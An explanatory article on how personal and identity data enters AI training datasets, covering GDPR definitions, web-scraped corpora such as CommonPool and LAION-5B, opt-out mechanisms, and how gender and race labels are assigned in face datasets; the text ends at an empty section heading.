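# Personal and Sensitive Information in AI Training Datasets: Collection, Anonymisation and Disclosure

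## Personal data, identity attributes and how training datasets are built

A training dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to set the internal parameters of a machine-learning model. The examples are passages of text for a language model, photographs for a face-recognition system, and perhaps old applications for a program that ranks job applicants. Much of this material is about people, including their names, faces, addresses and illnesses, and the traits by which others group them, such as gender, race, age or disability. A recorded trait of this kind is an identity attribute. The main law in Europe on information about people is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It defines several ordinary words differently from everyday speech, and many disputes about training data depend on those definitions.

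### Two kinds of training dataset

The largest datasets are unlabelled, meaning that nobody has marked what each example shows. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the usual range for language models as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nobody could assemble that much text by hand, so developers copy it from the web. Most start with Common Crawl, a US non-profit that keeps an archive of more than 300 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and the EU's own website are among the sites that appear most often in it. The archive excludes pages behind a login, and therefore much of social media.

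Many well-known text collections (C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb) are filtered versions of this one archive. Paris (2026) observes in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that they differ mainly in how their makers select languages, remove duplicates and score quality. One blog post with a phone number in it can therefore end up in a dozen corpora whose makers have never had any contact with the blogger.

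*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes an example of this filtering. The developers extracted 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. They removed roughly 1% of the pool by excluding pages with banned words in the address. A later rule dropped any document with fewer than five sentences, or with too many sentences that looked like junk. Rules like these sort pages by quality, so a well-written page about somebody's divorce would pass.

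Developers then add more deliberately chosen sources, such as code repositories and digitised books. Outsiders can seldom inspect the resulting dataset. Many companies publish a model's parameters, or "weights", but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that only a few projects release the training text.

Image collections follow the same pattern. DataComp CommonPool holds 12.8 billion image-text pairs, all copied from the web. The text in each pair appeared with the image online and was not written for the dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found personal information in the collection.

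Labelled datasets, in which people or software have attached a label to every example, are usually far smaller than unlabelled ones. A chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumonia", a job application "invited to interview", and a photograph of a face "female, 30–39". The model learns to predict the label from the rest of the example. An unlabelled dataset contains whatever people wrote or uploaded, but labelling adds a new statement about a person, which that person may never have made and might dispute. Developers often use both kinds to train one model, for example by training it on web text first and then adjusting it with a few thousand labelled examples.

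### The basic terms, on one CV

An invented CV gives the name Marta Lindqvist, an email address, a birth year (1988) and a postcode. It lists a job as a paediatric nurse since 2019 and a period as treasurer of a trade union branch. It also gives the name and phone number of a referee, Dr Okafor.

**Personal data** is any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being, not a company. The full definition in Article 4 GDPR mentions names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers. *CHAPTER I*, a copy of the GDPR's opening articles from the Luxembourg regulator CNPD, reproduces it. Every line of the CV is personal data as long as somebody can trace it to Lindqvist. The definition doesn't cover dead people. EU lawmakers are still debating how wide it should be as they negotiate the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal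 to amend the GDPR. *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, mentions this debate.

The word "relating" covers more than information that is directly about a person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation in July 2026. According to the draft, information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A car's service record is about the car, but it also relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge how productive the mechanic is. A taxi firm may collect the location of its cars to plan better routes, but the data can relate to the drivers through its effect, because it also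 shows when each driver takes a break.

A **data subject** is the person the information is about. Lindqvist and Dr Okafor are both data subjects, although Dr Okafor never sent the CV to anybody. Documents about one person very often contain data about others, and a dataset builder owes duties to all of them.

A **direct identifier** points to one person on its own. Lindqvist's email address does so, and her full name usually does, but that depends on the setting. A hospital may have only one Marta Lindqvist on its payroll, even if there are forty in the country. NIST's *SP 800-188* (2023), a guide for US government agencies on removing identities from data, defines a direct identifier as an attribute that is enough to uniquely identify a person within a specific operational context. American documents such as this guide also use the term "personally identifiable information" for information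 that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or in combination with other information.

A **quasi-identifier** identifies someone only in combination with other values. Many people were born in 1988, many live in Lindqvist's postcode, and thousands are paediatric nurses, but quite possibly only one person fits all three descriptions. The EDPB gives the example of a camera over a street where several passers-by wear black suits and several are walking dogs. Only one is doing both, so the combination identifies that person.

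The person in the example can be identified even though nobody knows their name. According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. Deleting the name from the CV is therefore rarely enough to take it outside the law. Even if a company replaces the name with a code (pseudonymisation), the CV remains personal data for anyone who can reasonably get hold of the key. Only anonymous data, which nobody can realistically tie to a person, falls outside the GDPR.

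The **controller** is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is legally responsible for that use. If a recruitment agency decides to keep Lindqvist's CV and train a ranking program on it, the agency is the controller. A cloud company that stores the file on the agency's instructions is a processor, which has fewer legal duties.

On the web, the roles are harder to assign because the organisation that copies the pages is often not the one that trains the model. Under a second consultation draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a developer that hires a firm to copy websites to its specification will generally be the controller, and the firm its processor. If the developer instead uses a dataset that someone else has already made, the developer and the dataset's maker are each, in principle, responsible for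 their own part. On that reading, every company that downloads a ready-made web corpus and trains on it can become a controller for the personal data in the same blog post.

### The special categories

Some personal data gets stronger protection. In Article 9 GDPR the European Union prohibits the use of the following kinds, its "special categories", unless one of ten exceptions applies:

- data about health, physical or mental
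- genetic data
- biometric data, where the purpose is to establish exactly who someone is
- data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation
- data revealing racial or ethnic origin
- data revealing political opinions
- data revealing trade union membership
- data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs

The word "revealing" means that a document can be covered without stating the fact outright. Lindqvist's CV doesn't contain the words "union member", for example, but a branch treasurer is presumably one. The preamble to the GDPR explains that a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. A folder of portraits is therefore not automatically biometric data, but the numerical face templates that a recognition system computes from them to tell people apart are.

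Article 9 does not list gender, age or financial data, even though EU equality law forbids employers to discriminate by sex or age. An annotator who labels faces by gender and age is therefore recording ordinary personal data, but adding race labels means recording data covered by Article 9. Article 9 also covers disability, because the preamble counts it as health data. Criminal convictions fall outside Article 9 but have their own restrictive rules in Article 10.

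The law still covers data that is not on the list. Lindqvist's birth year and salary are personal data, and a controller needs a legal ground to use them, but the additional prohibition does not apply.

### Private, sensitive, personal

The words "private", "sensitive" and "personal" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. Information is private if its subject keeps it from others; NIST defines the related term "non-public personal information" as information about a person that is not publicly known. Information is sensitive if its disclosure could do harm. It is personal if it relates to an identifiable human being, and this property determines whether the GDPR applies.

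| Example | Private? | Sensitive? | Personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public professional profile | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Leaked medical photograph | Yes, until the leak | Yes | Yes, if the patient is identifiable |
| A city's average age | No | No | No |

The GDPR has no general exemption for publicly available personal data. Article 14 requires a controller that obtained data from somewhere other than the data subject to disclose the source and, where applicable, whether it was publicly accessible. That duty would be pointless if the law did not cover published data. Public profiles still cause the most trouble in practice, because developers are tempted to assume they may use anything the public can read. Even basic details in a profile can put someone at risk. For a person hiding from a violent former partner, the name of an employer and a town may be the most dangerous facts on the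 page.

The leaked photograph is no longer secret, but it is still health data. One of the ten exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public", but a patient whose hospital was hacked has not made the photograph public. Whether the photograph is personal data depends on what it shows and what is attached to it. A face or a distinctive tattoo would make it personal data, and so would a file name with a patient number, for anyone able to look the number up. A close-up of a common rash with nothing attached might identify no one.

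The average age describes a population. Someone could use it to guess that a particular resident is around 41, and that guess would be personal data about the resident, but the average still would not be. The EDPB reasons the same way about the sentence "Green is a popular colour", which someone might use to conclude that a man called Connor likes green. The size of the group matters a great deal, because publishing the average age of a household of two would let anyone who knows one member's age calculate the other's.

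In its public guidance, the European Commission informally calls the special categories of personal data "sensitive", but this legal list only partly matches the word's ordinary meaning. A bishop's religion is on the list even though it is public knowledge and harms nobody, while a record of someone's gambling debts is not on the list even though it could ruin them. It is safer to use "special category" for data on the legal list and "sensitive" for data that carries a risk of harm.

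### What the GDPR does

Under the GDPR, a controller needs at least one of six legal grounds to use personal data, of which consent is only one, and for special categories of data it also needs an Article 9 exception. It must have a definite purpose and collect no more data than that purpose requires. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, delete or anonymise it once the purpose no longer requires identifying people, and be able to prove that it has met all these conditions. Data subjects have the right, within limits, to be informed, to see their data, to have it corrected or erased, and to object to its use.

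The GDPR applies to any organisation established in the EU, wherever its servers are. It also applies to organisations elsewhere if their use of the data is connected with offering goods or services to people in the EU, or with monitoring those people's behaviour there. The data subject's nationality is irrelevant. A website does not count as an offer to people in the EU merely because they can open it. Purely personal or household activity is exempt, and separate rules govern the police. When a dataset mixes personal data with other material, as nearly every web corpus does, the GDPR covers the personal part. The EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless its holder handles the parts separately.

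The law regulates the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything one can do with it. The definition that the CNPD reproduces includes collection, storage, use, disclosure and erasure. For a web dataset, the EDPB counts extraction, cleaning, structuring and storing as processing operations, and training a model on the personal data that remains is a further use. Collecting data lawfully therefore does not make every later use lawful. The recruitment agency may have lawfully collected Lindqvist's CV to fill a vacancy. If it decides two years later to train a ranking program on the CVs in its files, it has to ask whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and whether it should still have kept the CV.

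## How personal data gets into training datasets

Developers can get personal data by copying it from websites, downloading a collection that someone else has copied, licensing or buying it from a company that holds it, reusing what customers type and upload, or paying volunteers for it. The first two routes supply most of the material for large models, and the people concerned know least about them. The EDPB notes in its draft guidelines that web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites, usually happens without those people's knowledge. Nobody asks them before copying a page they have posted, though they can delete the page later.

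The EDPB calls scraping targeted if the developer sets criteria, such as one language or one group of websites, and untargeted if a program follows every link it finds. Developers know less about whose data they have collected when the scraping is less selective.

### One CV, from upload to training

Suppose that Marta Lindqvist, the nurse with the invented CV, put a picture of it on her own website in 2019. It could have ended up in the image collection DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes how its makers built it:

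1. Common Crawl's program visits the website and stores the page in its archive. CommonPool draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022.
2. CommonPool's makers extract every image link from the archive, together with the short description that web pages attach to images for accessibility. They drop repeated links.
3. They download the pictures, successfully in 16.8 billion cases.
4. Software discards pornographic and offensive material and marks the position of every face it detects. A CV passes.
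5. The makers remove pictures that also occur in the tests used to evaluate models, which leaves 12.8 billion.
6. They publish a table of links, descriptions and technical details, without the pictures.
7. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a script that fetches each picture from its original address.
8. The user trains a model on the result.

The paper also maps the people and organisations involved, and separates roles that are easy to confuse. Besides the data subject, there is a data owner, who usually holds the copyright, and an uploader, who put the picture online. Lindqvist is all three for her CV. Her referee, Dr Okafor, is only a data subject and would have to ask her to take it down. Applied to the CV, the map looks like this:

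| Step | Who could act | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Lindqvist, or the company hosting her site | Delete the picture or block crawlers | Copies on other sites |
| Crawl | Common Crawl | Skip the site | Archive files already published |
| Extraction and filtering | CommonPool's makers | Leave the link out | The picture and the archived page |
| Release | CommonPool's makers, or Hugging Face, the platform that distributes the list | Delete the row | Lists that users already have |
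| Download | Each dataset user | Delete the picture | Every other user's copy |
| Training | Each model developer | Train again without the CV | Older models in circulation |

None of the parties in the table can take back the copies made at the next step. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including smaller subsets, 2.2 million times by the time of the paper.

### What an audit found in CommonPool

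In April 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool with its default settings. It contains 12.8 million randomly chosen image-caption pairs, 0.1% of the full dataset. They used one program to extract text from the images and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Presidio wrongly flagged many items, for instance by mistaking random digits for account numbers, so the researchers inspected flagged items themselves and counted only the ones they could confirm.

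Pictures found in the CommonPool dataset showed credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. One of the social security numbers appeared in a military document that an account in the holder's name had posted on social media. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the post would not have removed that copy. Another picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. In 22 cases, a caption or picture named someone and disclosed their sexual orientation.

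The researchers studied CVs most closely. A keyword search found 3,770 candidate images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After removing illegible and obviously fake documents, the researchers had 805 CVs. They matched 168 of these to a real person online, usually on LinkedIn, by at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaled up to the full dataset, the 168 matches give a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000 images. The paper's figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval and covers only CVs that could be matched to someone online. Multiplying all 805 by a thousand gives roughly 800,000 apparently genuine CVs.

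Of the 168 matched CVs, 112 included a physical address. Some listed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Others included the birth dates of the applicant's children or the contact details of referees, who had probably never seen the document online.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces. A program called SCRFD marks each face, and the download script blurs the marked areas unless the user switches blurring off. In the makers' own test, 75.87% of the areas SCRFD marked were really faces (its precision), and it marked 90.53% of the real faces (its recall), so it missed nearly one in ten. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, did better on both measures, with 86.09% precision and 93.75% recall. But anyone who wants a collection of faces can use the same marks to cut the faces out of the images.

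Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images from the sample to find faces that SCRFD had missed. Rekognition flagged a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had marked none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed a human face in 854; the rest were drawings or mistakes. If the same rate of 0.854% holds across all 12.8 billion images, about 109 million contain a missed face, with a confidence interval of 100 to 119 million.

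That estimate counts images rather than people. It is also a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and images where SCRFD detected one face but missed another. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise from the picture alone. The risk is greater when other information identifies the person, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

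A random sample like this can prove that something is present and estimate how common it is, but it cannot prove that something is absent. An item that occurs a thousand times in the full dataset has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a 0.1% sample. The researchers concentrated on English text, so they will have missed a good deal in other languages. They often couldn't tell whether a document came from a data breach or from its owner. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so earlier users had downloaded pictures the researchers never saw. Finding a CV in a dataset also doesn't show that a model trained on it can reproduce the CV.

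### LAION-5B

CommonPool follows the method of an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, a list of about 5 billion image links that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. Developers used subsets of LAION-5B to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, although LAION had advised against using the dataset in deployed systems without careful investigation. Nobody outside the companies can say which commercial models were trained on CommonPool, but the models trained on LAION-5B probably used many of the same images, because the two datasets overlap substantially.

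In December 2023 the researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset down, and in August 2024 released a version without the links to the detected material. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, however, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". The dataset does list links rather than store the images, but those links lead each new user to download pictures that might otherwise have stayed obscure.

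### Opt-outs in practice

Website owners who want to keep crawlers out usually use robots.txt, a small text file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. It can identify crawlers by name, such as Common Crawl's CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot. The file doesn't block access, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

Few sites use robots.txt or similar signals to refuse AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that the share refusing ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The true rates are probably higher, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak domains suggested that such lists miss about a third of the refusals there.

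Many site owners had not made the decision themselves. The default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of the refusals, depending on the country. Where a company turned the refusal on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites had it. Where owners had to turn it on, at most 2.1% did. These figures reflect defaults more than what people want, and the lack of a refusal on the other 96% or more of sites does not show consent. The figures also cover site owners, who may not be the people whose data is published. Lindqvist decides for her own website, but if a job board publishes her CV, the board or its software supplier decides.

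*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined English-language pairs from the 50 most common domains in CommonPool and found that about 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping. Among pairs from sites whose robots.txt mentioned GPTBot, 93.1% came from sites that blocked it completely. But the CommonPool download script does not identify itself as GPTBot, so these bans do not apply to it. Rules for all crawlers would apply, but only 3.9% of pairs from sites with such rules were entirely off limits. In any case, Hong and colleagues found that the script ignores robots.txt and follows only tags that a site attaches to individual images.

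Many of the sites also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, yet their pages are in CommonPool, which was built from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the block after it had copied their pages. A crawler checks robots.txt when it visits, so a block added later doesn't remove pages from the archive or from datasets that others have already built from it.

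Releasing links instead of pictures gives refusals some effect even after the links have been collected. In the 2025 audit, 19.0% of failed downloads were due to the server denying access. If Lindqvist deletes her CV, later users of CommonPool will not get the picture, though earlier users keep their copies and the caption with her name stays in the list. *EgoSpeak* (2025) describes a conversation dataset that released only the identifiers of YouTube videos, so that a creator who deletes a video also removes it from the dataset for future users, though a podcast guest would still have to ask the creator to delete it.

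Removal tools leave the work to the people whose data was collected. Hugging Face has connected its platform to a Spawning AI tool that lets people search CommonPool and request removal, but this helps only those who already suspect they are in it. Common Crawl says that it honours removal requests, but also that it cannot edit its archive files after publication.

The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove Times articles already in its archive, and that November a spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the journalist Alex Reisner later found many Times articles still there. MediaPost's *Lecturing Common Crawl publishers tell nonprofit* quotes Danielle Coffey, head of the publishers' group News/Media Alliance, accusing Common Crawl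 of "failing to honor our opt outs to remove content already taken".

Common Crawl denies lying to publishers. Both sides may be describing the same situation, since Common Crawl can stop crawling a site while the old files stay online. Common Crawl (2025) has also published a list of all the legal opt-out requests it has received, because many users of the archive did not know about them. Users decide whether to act on the list. If a newspaper with a legal department cannot get its articles removed, an individual is unlikely to get a CV removed.

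Developers can also apply later refusals to data collected earlier, as the makers of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, did. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they ranked web domains by amount of text and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They fetched each available robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If it blocked AI crawlers, they deleted that site's text from all crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. They kept sites with no available file, so they again treated the lack of a stated refusal as permission. Still, the modest loss weakens the argument that respecting late refusals is impractical for web text.

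The method is harder to apply to images. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, extended it to them but could use it only where a dataset records the page on which the image appeared. In MINT-1T, which does, the rule removed roughly 2% of the material. A stricter rule, keeping only domains whose robots.txt was on file, would have removed about 96%. The developers could not apply site owners' refusals where a dataset keeps only the address of the image host, as CommonPool does. Lee and colleagues recommend recording the page address, which would solve this problem.

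Even the Apertus method works only before training. A site owner who opted out after January 2025 could keep a page out of the new training data for Apertus 1.5, but the first version had already been trained on it, and Apertus 1.5 continues from that version's parameters.

### Licensed data, customers' data and volunteers

When AI developers license personal data, the permission seldom comes from the people the data describes. If a job board licenses its CVs to a developer, the two companies sign the contract, and jobseekers know about it only if the board tells them. Their best chance to refuse is to delete their profiles before the board hands over the data. Afterwards, they have to approach both companies. If the developer buys from a data broker instead, the people in the data may never have heard of the seller.

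A licence can give the developer permission under copyright law, but that permission is not a legal ground for using Lindqvist's personal data. People also read too much into free licences. CommonPool's licence, for example, allows commercial use of its table of links but does not cover the linked pictures.

Companies that run chatbots and other online services already hold large amounts of text and images from their customers. Customers know which company they are dealing with and may be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training, but the people they write about have no such option. If a recruiter pastes a job applicant's CV into a chatbot for a summary, any choice about training belongs to the recruiter, and the applicant will probably never find out that the CV was shared.

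People who use a software tool may not know that their usage records could be published. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes a public text dataset built from the usage records of a web-scraping tool, which sent those records to its makers by default. Users could opt out, but nobody asked them whether their records could be published, and the makers acknowledge that this is weaker than opt-in consent. The records include content from the web pages that users scraped, so they can also contain data about people who never used the tool. The makers audited all 93,695 rows by running a privacy filter and searching for eight formats of login credential. Hong and colleagues warn that automated checks in general can miss personal details that fit no pattern.

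Paid volunteers have the most say over their data, because they can read what it is for before they agree, and some projects, such as Sony AI's photo collection FHIBE, let them withdraw later. The collector can then delete its copy, but a model already trained on the data keeps the same parameters until its developer retrains it. The term "informed consent" is sometimes used more loosely. *EgoSpeak* uses it for choosing podcasts and interviews whose participants had probably agreed to public recording, which is not the same as agreeing to train an AI system. Recruiting volunteers is slow and expensive, so it suits test sets and small labelled datasets better than datasets with billions of items.

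## How gender and other identity labels are assigned

A "gender" column in a training dataset can hold four kinds of label. A self-reported label is the person's own answer to a question. A perceived label is an annotator's impression from a photograph. An inferred label is a program's guess from a face, a first name or a title such as "Ms". A recorded label was copied from a passport or a hospital file. All four look the same, usually "male" and "female" or 0 and 1, so users can't tell which kind they have unless the dataset's makers documented it.

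Suppose Dr Okafor, the referee on Marta Lindqvist's CV, is called Sasha, is non-binary, and has a Nigerian father, a Polish mother and an Irish passport.

| Kind of label | Source | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Staff survey | Non-binary | Nigerian and Polish |
| Perceived | Annotator looking at a staff photograph | Male | Black |
| Inferred | Program given only the name | Female | African |
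| Recorded | Passport | F | None (nationality: Irish) |

Sasha's gender labels differ because they were assigned in different ways, not because of a typing error. The annotator went by short hair and a tie, the program used a list in which most people called Sasha are women, and the passport office copied an entry made at birth. The program's label matches the passport only by coincidence, since the program would also have labelled a man called Sasha as female.

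Race adds a further difficulty because the categories vary. Okafor's answer does not fit a form that allows one choice, and a nationality is not an ethnicity. Official records can also contradict each other. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) describes MORPH, a collection of photographs from public records in which 33 people had a different race from one image to the next. The team that cleaned the labels used the majority value, judged race from the pictures, or entered "Other", so MORPH's race column mixes recorded labels with perceived ones.

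### Labels from annotators and software

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. One label is "Male" and none is "Female", so women are recorded as "not male". Its makers credited the labels to a "professional labeling company". *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller description of the labelers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China over three months. If they shared the work equally, each assigned about 162,000 labels, or some 2,500 per working day.

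Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found no published account of how the labellers chose the values, so they tested the labels. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the images and disagreed about "Male" on 23 and about "Attractive" on 377. In a larger sample, two people agreed on a correct value for each face, and by that standard 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.18% of the "not male" labels were wrong. These error rates are low for CelebA, where 43.4% of the "bald" labels failed the same check. The check measures agreement between observers who saw a cropped face, so a value they all agreed on could still be wrong.

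UTKFace, a collection of about 24,000 faces, has labels for age, gender and race. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) describes them as "apparent", meaning that the people shown did not supply them. According to the dataset's website, an algorithm called DEX estimated the labels and a human annotator checked them. An annotator who sees the algorithm's estimate first may be inclined to accept it.

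Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* because the large majority of faces in earlier collections were white. They gathered 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judge each one. If at least two workers agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and it was discarded if they disagreed too. Gender had only two options, so at least two workers always agreed, and a face that split them two to one was still labelled simply "male" or "female". Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the faces where its prediction differed from the label.

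Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US census's race categories. They counted Latino as a race, reasoning that people can judge it from a face, and divided some groups further. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples of either. Each face got one of seven labels, with none for mixed ancestry. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which uses the dataset, writes "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder that someone other than the person pictured chose the label.

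Models trained on FairFace can label other datasets. *ImageAttributionBench* (2026) used FairFace as a "gender and race detector" to draw a balanced sample from two existing face collections. The sample is balanced according to software trained on crowdworkers' impressions, and nobody asked the people in the photographs for their own gender or race.

### Labels from the people themselves

Meta asked participants in its Casual Conversations dataset to state their own age and gender, which *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) presents as the dataset's distinguishing feature. Meta paid people in five US cities to appear in the dataset's 45,186 videos. The options for gender were male, female, other and no answer, but only a few videos fall under the last two. Annotators judged participants' skin tone using the six-type Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology. A second version covers 5,567 people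 in seven countries and adds self-reported disability. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues object in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) that Meta gave no details of how it obtained consent for that version.

Xiang's team at Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, which holds 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and areas. It is for testing AI systems. Users may not train models on it, except to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias. Commercial vendors recruited the participants. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, set out the consent procedure, which worked roughly like this:

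1. The vendor checked that the person was an adult and could answer two of three English questions, since all the documents were in English.
2. An invitation explained that the pictures and personal details would be public, what the pay was, and what could go wrong, including deepfakes and the use of someone's picture for a false online identity.
3. Everyone who posed in a picture signed a consent form. It covered the sharing of face, body and biometric data, and transfers to the US and other countries that may protect data less well.
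4. The participant uploaded up to ten pictures and filled in the labels.
5. Participants can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their pay. Sony allows itself 30 days to confirm who is asking, publish a new version without the data, and email all users to delete the old one.

Withdrawal does not affect software or publications that others have already derived from the data. Sony also told vendors not to reward participants for recruiting others and not to help people sign up, so that nobody would feel rushed through the form. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part.

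Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality, country of residence, height, weight and skin tone, and described their hair, eyes and facial marks. They could also disclose a disability or pregnancy. They described what they were doing in the picture, and where. For pronouns and the more detailed ancestry categories, they could choose "prefer not to say", and free-text boxes allowed answers that were not on the list. Sony publishes disability, pregnancy, height, weight and country of residence only as totals. Professional annotators labelled features that can be measured in the image, such as body outlines and head pose. Checkers could record a second opinion on visible traits such as eye colour, but it did not replace the participant's answer. Sony told the vendors not to check pronouns.

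Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns rather than gender identity or sex, which can be very sensitive, because people tend to use pronouns openly. They chose ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries. (One list in the datasheet names gender identity and biological sex as self-reported fields, but the datasheet's table of labels and the paper both list pronouns.) Pronouns are not quite the same as gender, since a non-binary person may use "she", but the paper treats some results for pronouns as results about gender. For example, the image model CLIP gave people with he/him pronouns a gender-neutral description with probability 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people with she/her pronouns. Xiang and colleagues read this as a sign that the model treats men as the default.

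Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the images was 12 times that. Sony collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and rejected most of them, including 5,855 with faulty consent or copyright forms. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The total comes to about $74 per published image. Even at $10.75 each, collecting as many images as CommonPool contains would cost roughly $138 billion.

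Paying people also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the sender was not the person shown. They then searched online by hand for the pictures of a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, and found pictures of 14 (3.5%). Some of the 14 may have posted the pictures themselves. But vendors paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave senders a reason to submit a stranger's photograph. In that case, the sender would have made up the stranger's "self-reported" pronouns.

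### Surveys of practice, and what has changed

FHIBE is unusual. For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences on pattern recognition. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable and 60.3% as a matter of bodily features. The last two figures are lower partly because many papers did not address those questions. Keyes also found 12 studies of online behaviour and similar subjects that used such software as a tool. None discussed the limits of the software's model of gender, though one compared its output with Twitter biographies. The software classified 82% of users who called themselves a girl, wife or mother as female, and 86% of those who used words such as "guy" or "dad" as male.

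Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, ran a similar test on commercial services. They collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and took the hashtag as the person's own label. Four services classified gender:

| Hashtag | Average share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% |
| #man | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% |
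| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% |

The figure was zero because the services could answer only "male" or "female" (one used "masculine" and "feminine"). Hashtags are a rough form of self-report, and some trans men will have used #man, which would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the real one. Microsoft, which ran one of the four services, announced in 2022 that it would remove gender classification from its service.

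A 2020 survey by Scheuerman and colleagues examined 92 image databases used in facial-analysis research. In 33 of them, every image was labelled by gender, and in 15 of those, also by race. The survey found explanations of how gender was assigned for only 4 of the 33, and of how race was assigned for 6 of the 15. One database, PubFig, had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for "female". In another, a set of parliamentarians' portraits, each gender label was based on a combination of name, title and appearance. Racial categories followed no common scheme, though *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) reported that a standard one was emerging.

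Some newer papers are more careful about how they describe identity labels. *HumaniBench* (2025), a test set built from news photographs, describes its gender and race labels as perceived, not self-identified. Its annotators were told to enter "unknown" rather than guess. *MIBE* (2026) reports the demographic traits of its subjects "as depicted". The people in its main test set are computer-generated, so they cannot self-identify.

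Other papers have automated the old practice of inferring identity labels from appearance. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to sort 94,000 face images by age, by six ethnic groups and by "Estimated Gender assigned at birth", with two options. The gender label is inferred, although its name refers to something recorded at birth, which a photograph can't show. One of the three image sources, SFHQ, consists of synthetic faces, for which no birth record exists. A handful of papers can't establish a trend, and the 2020 count would have to be repeated to find out how common careful labelling has become.

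### How wrong labels hide a gap

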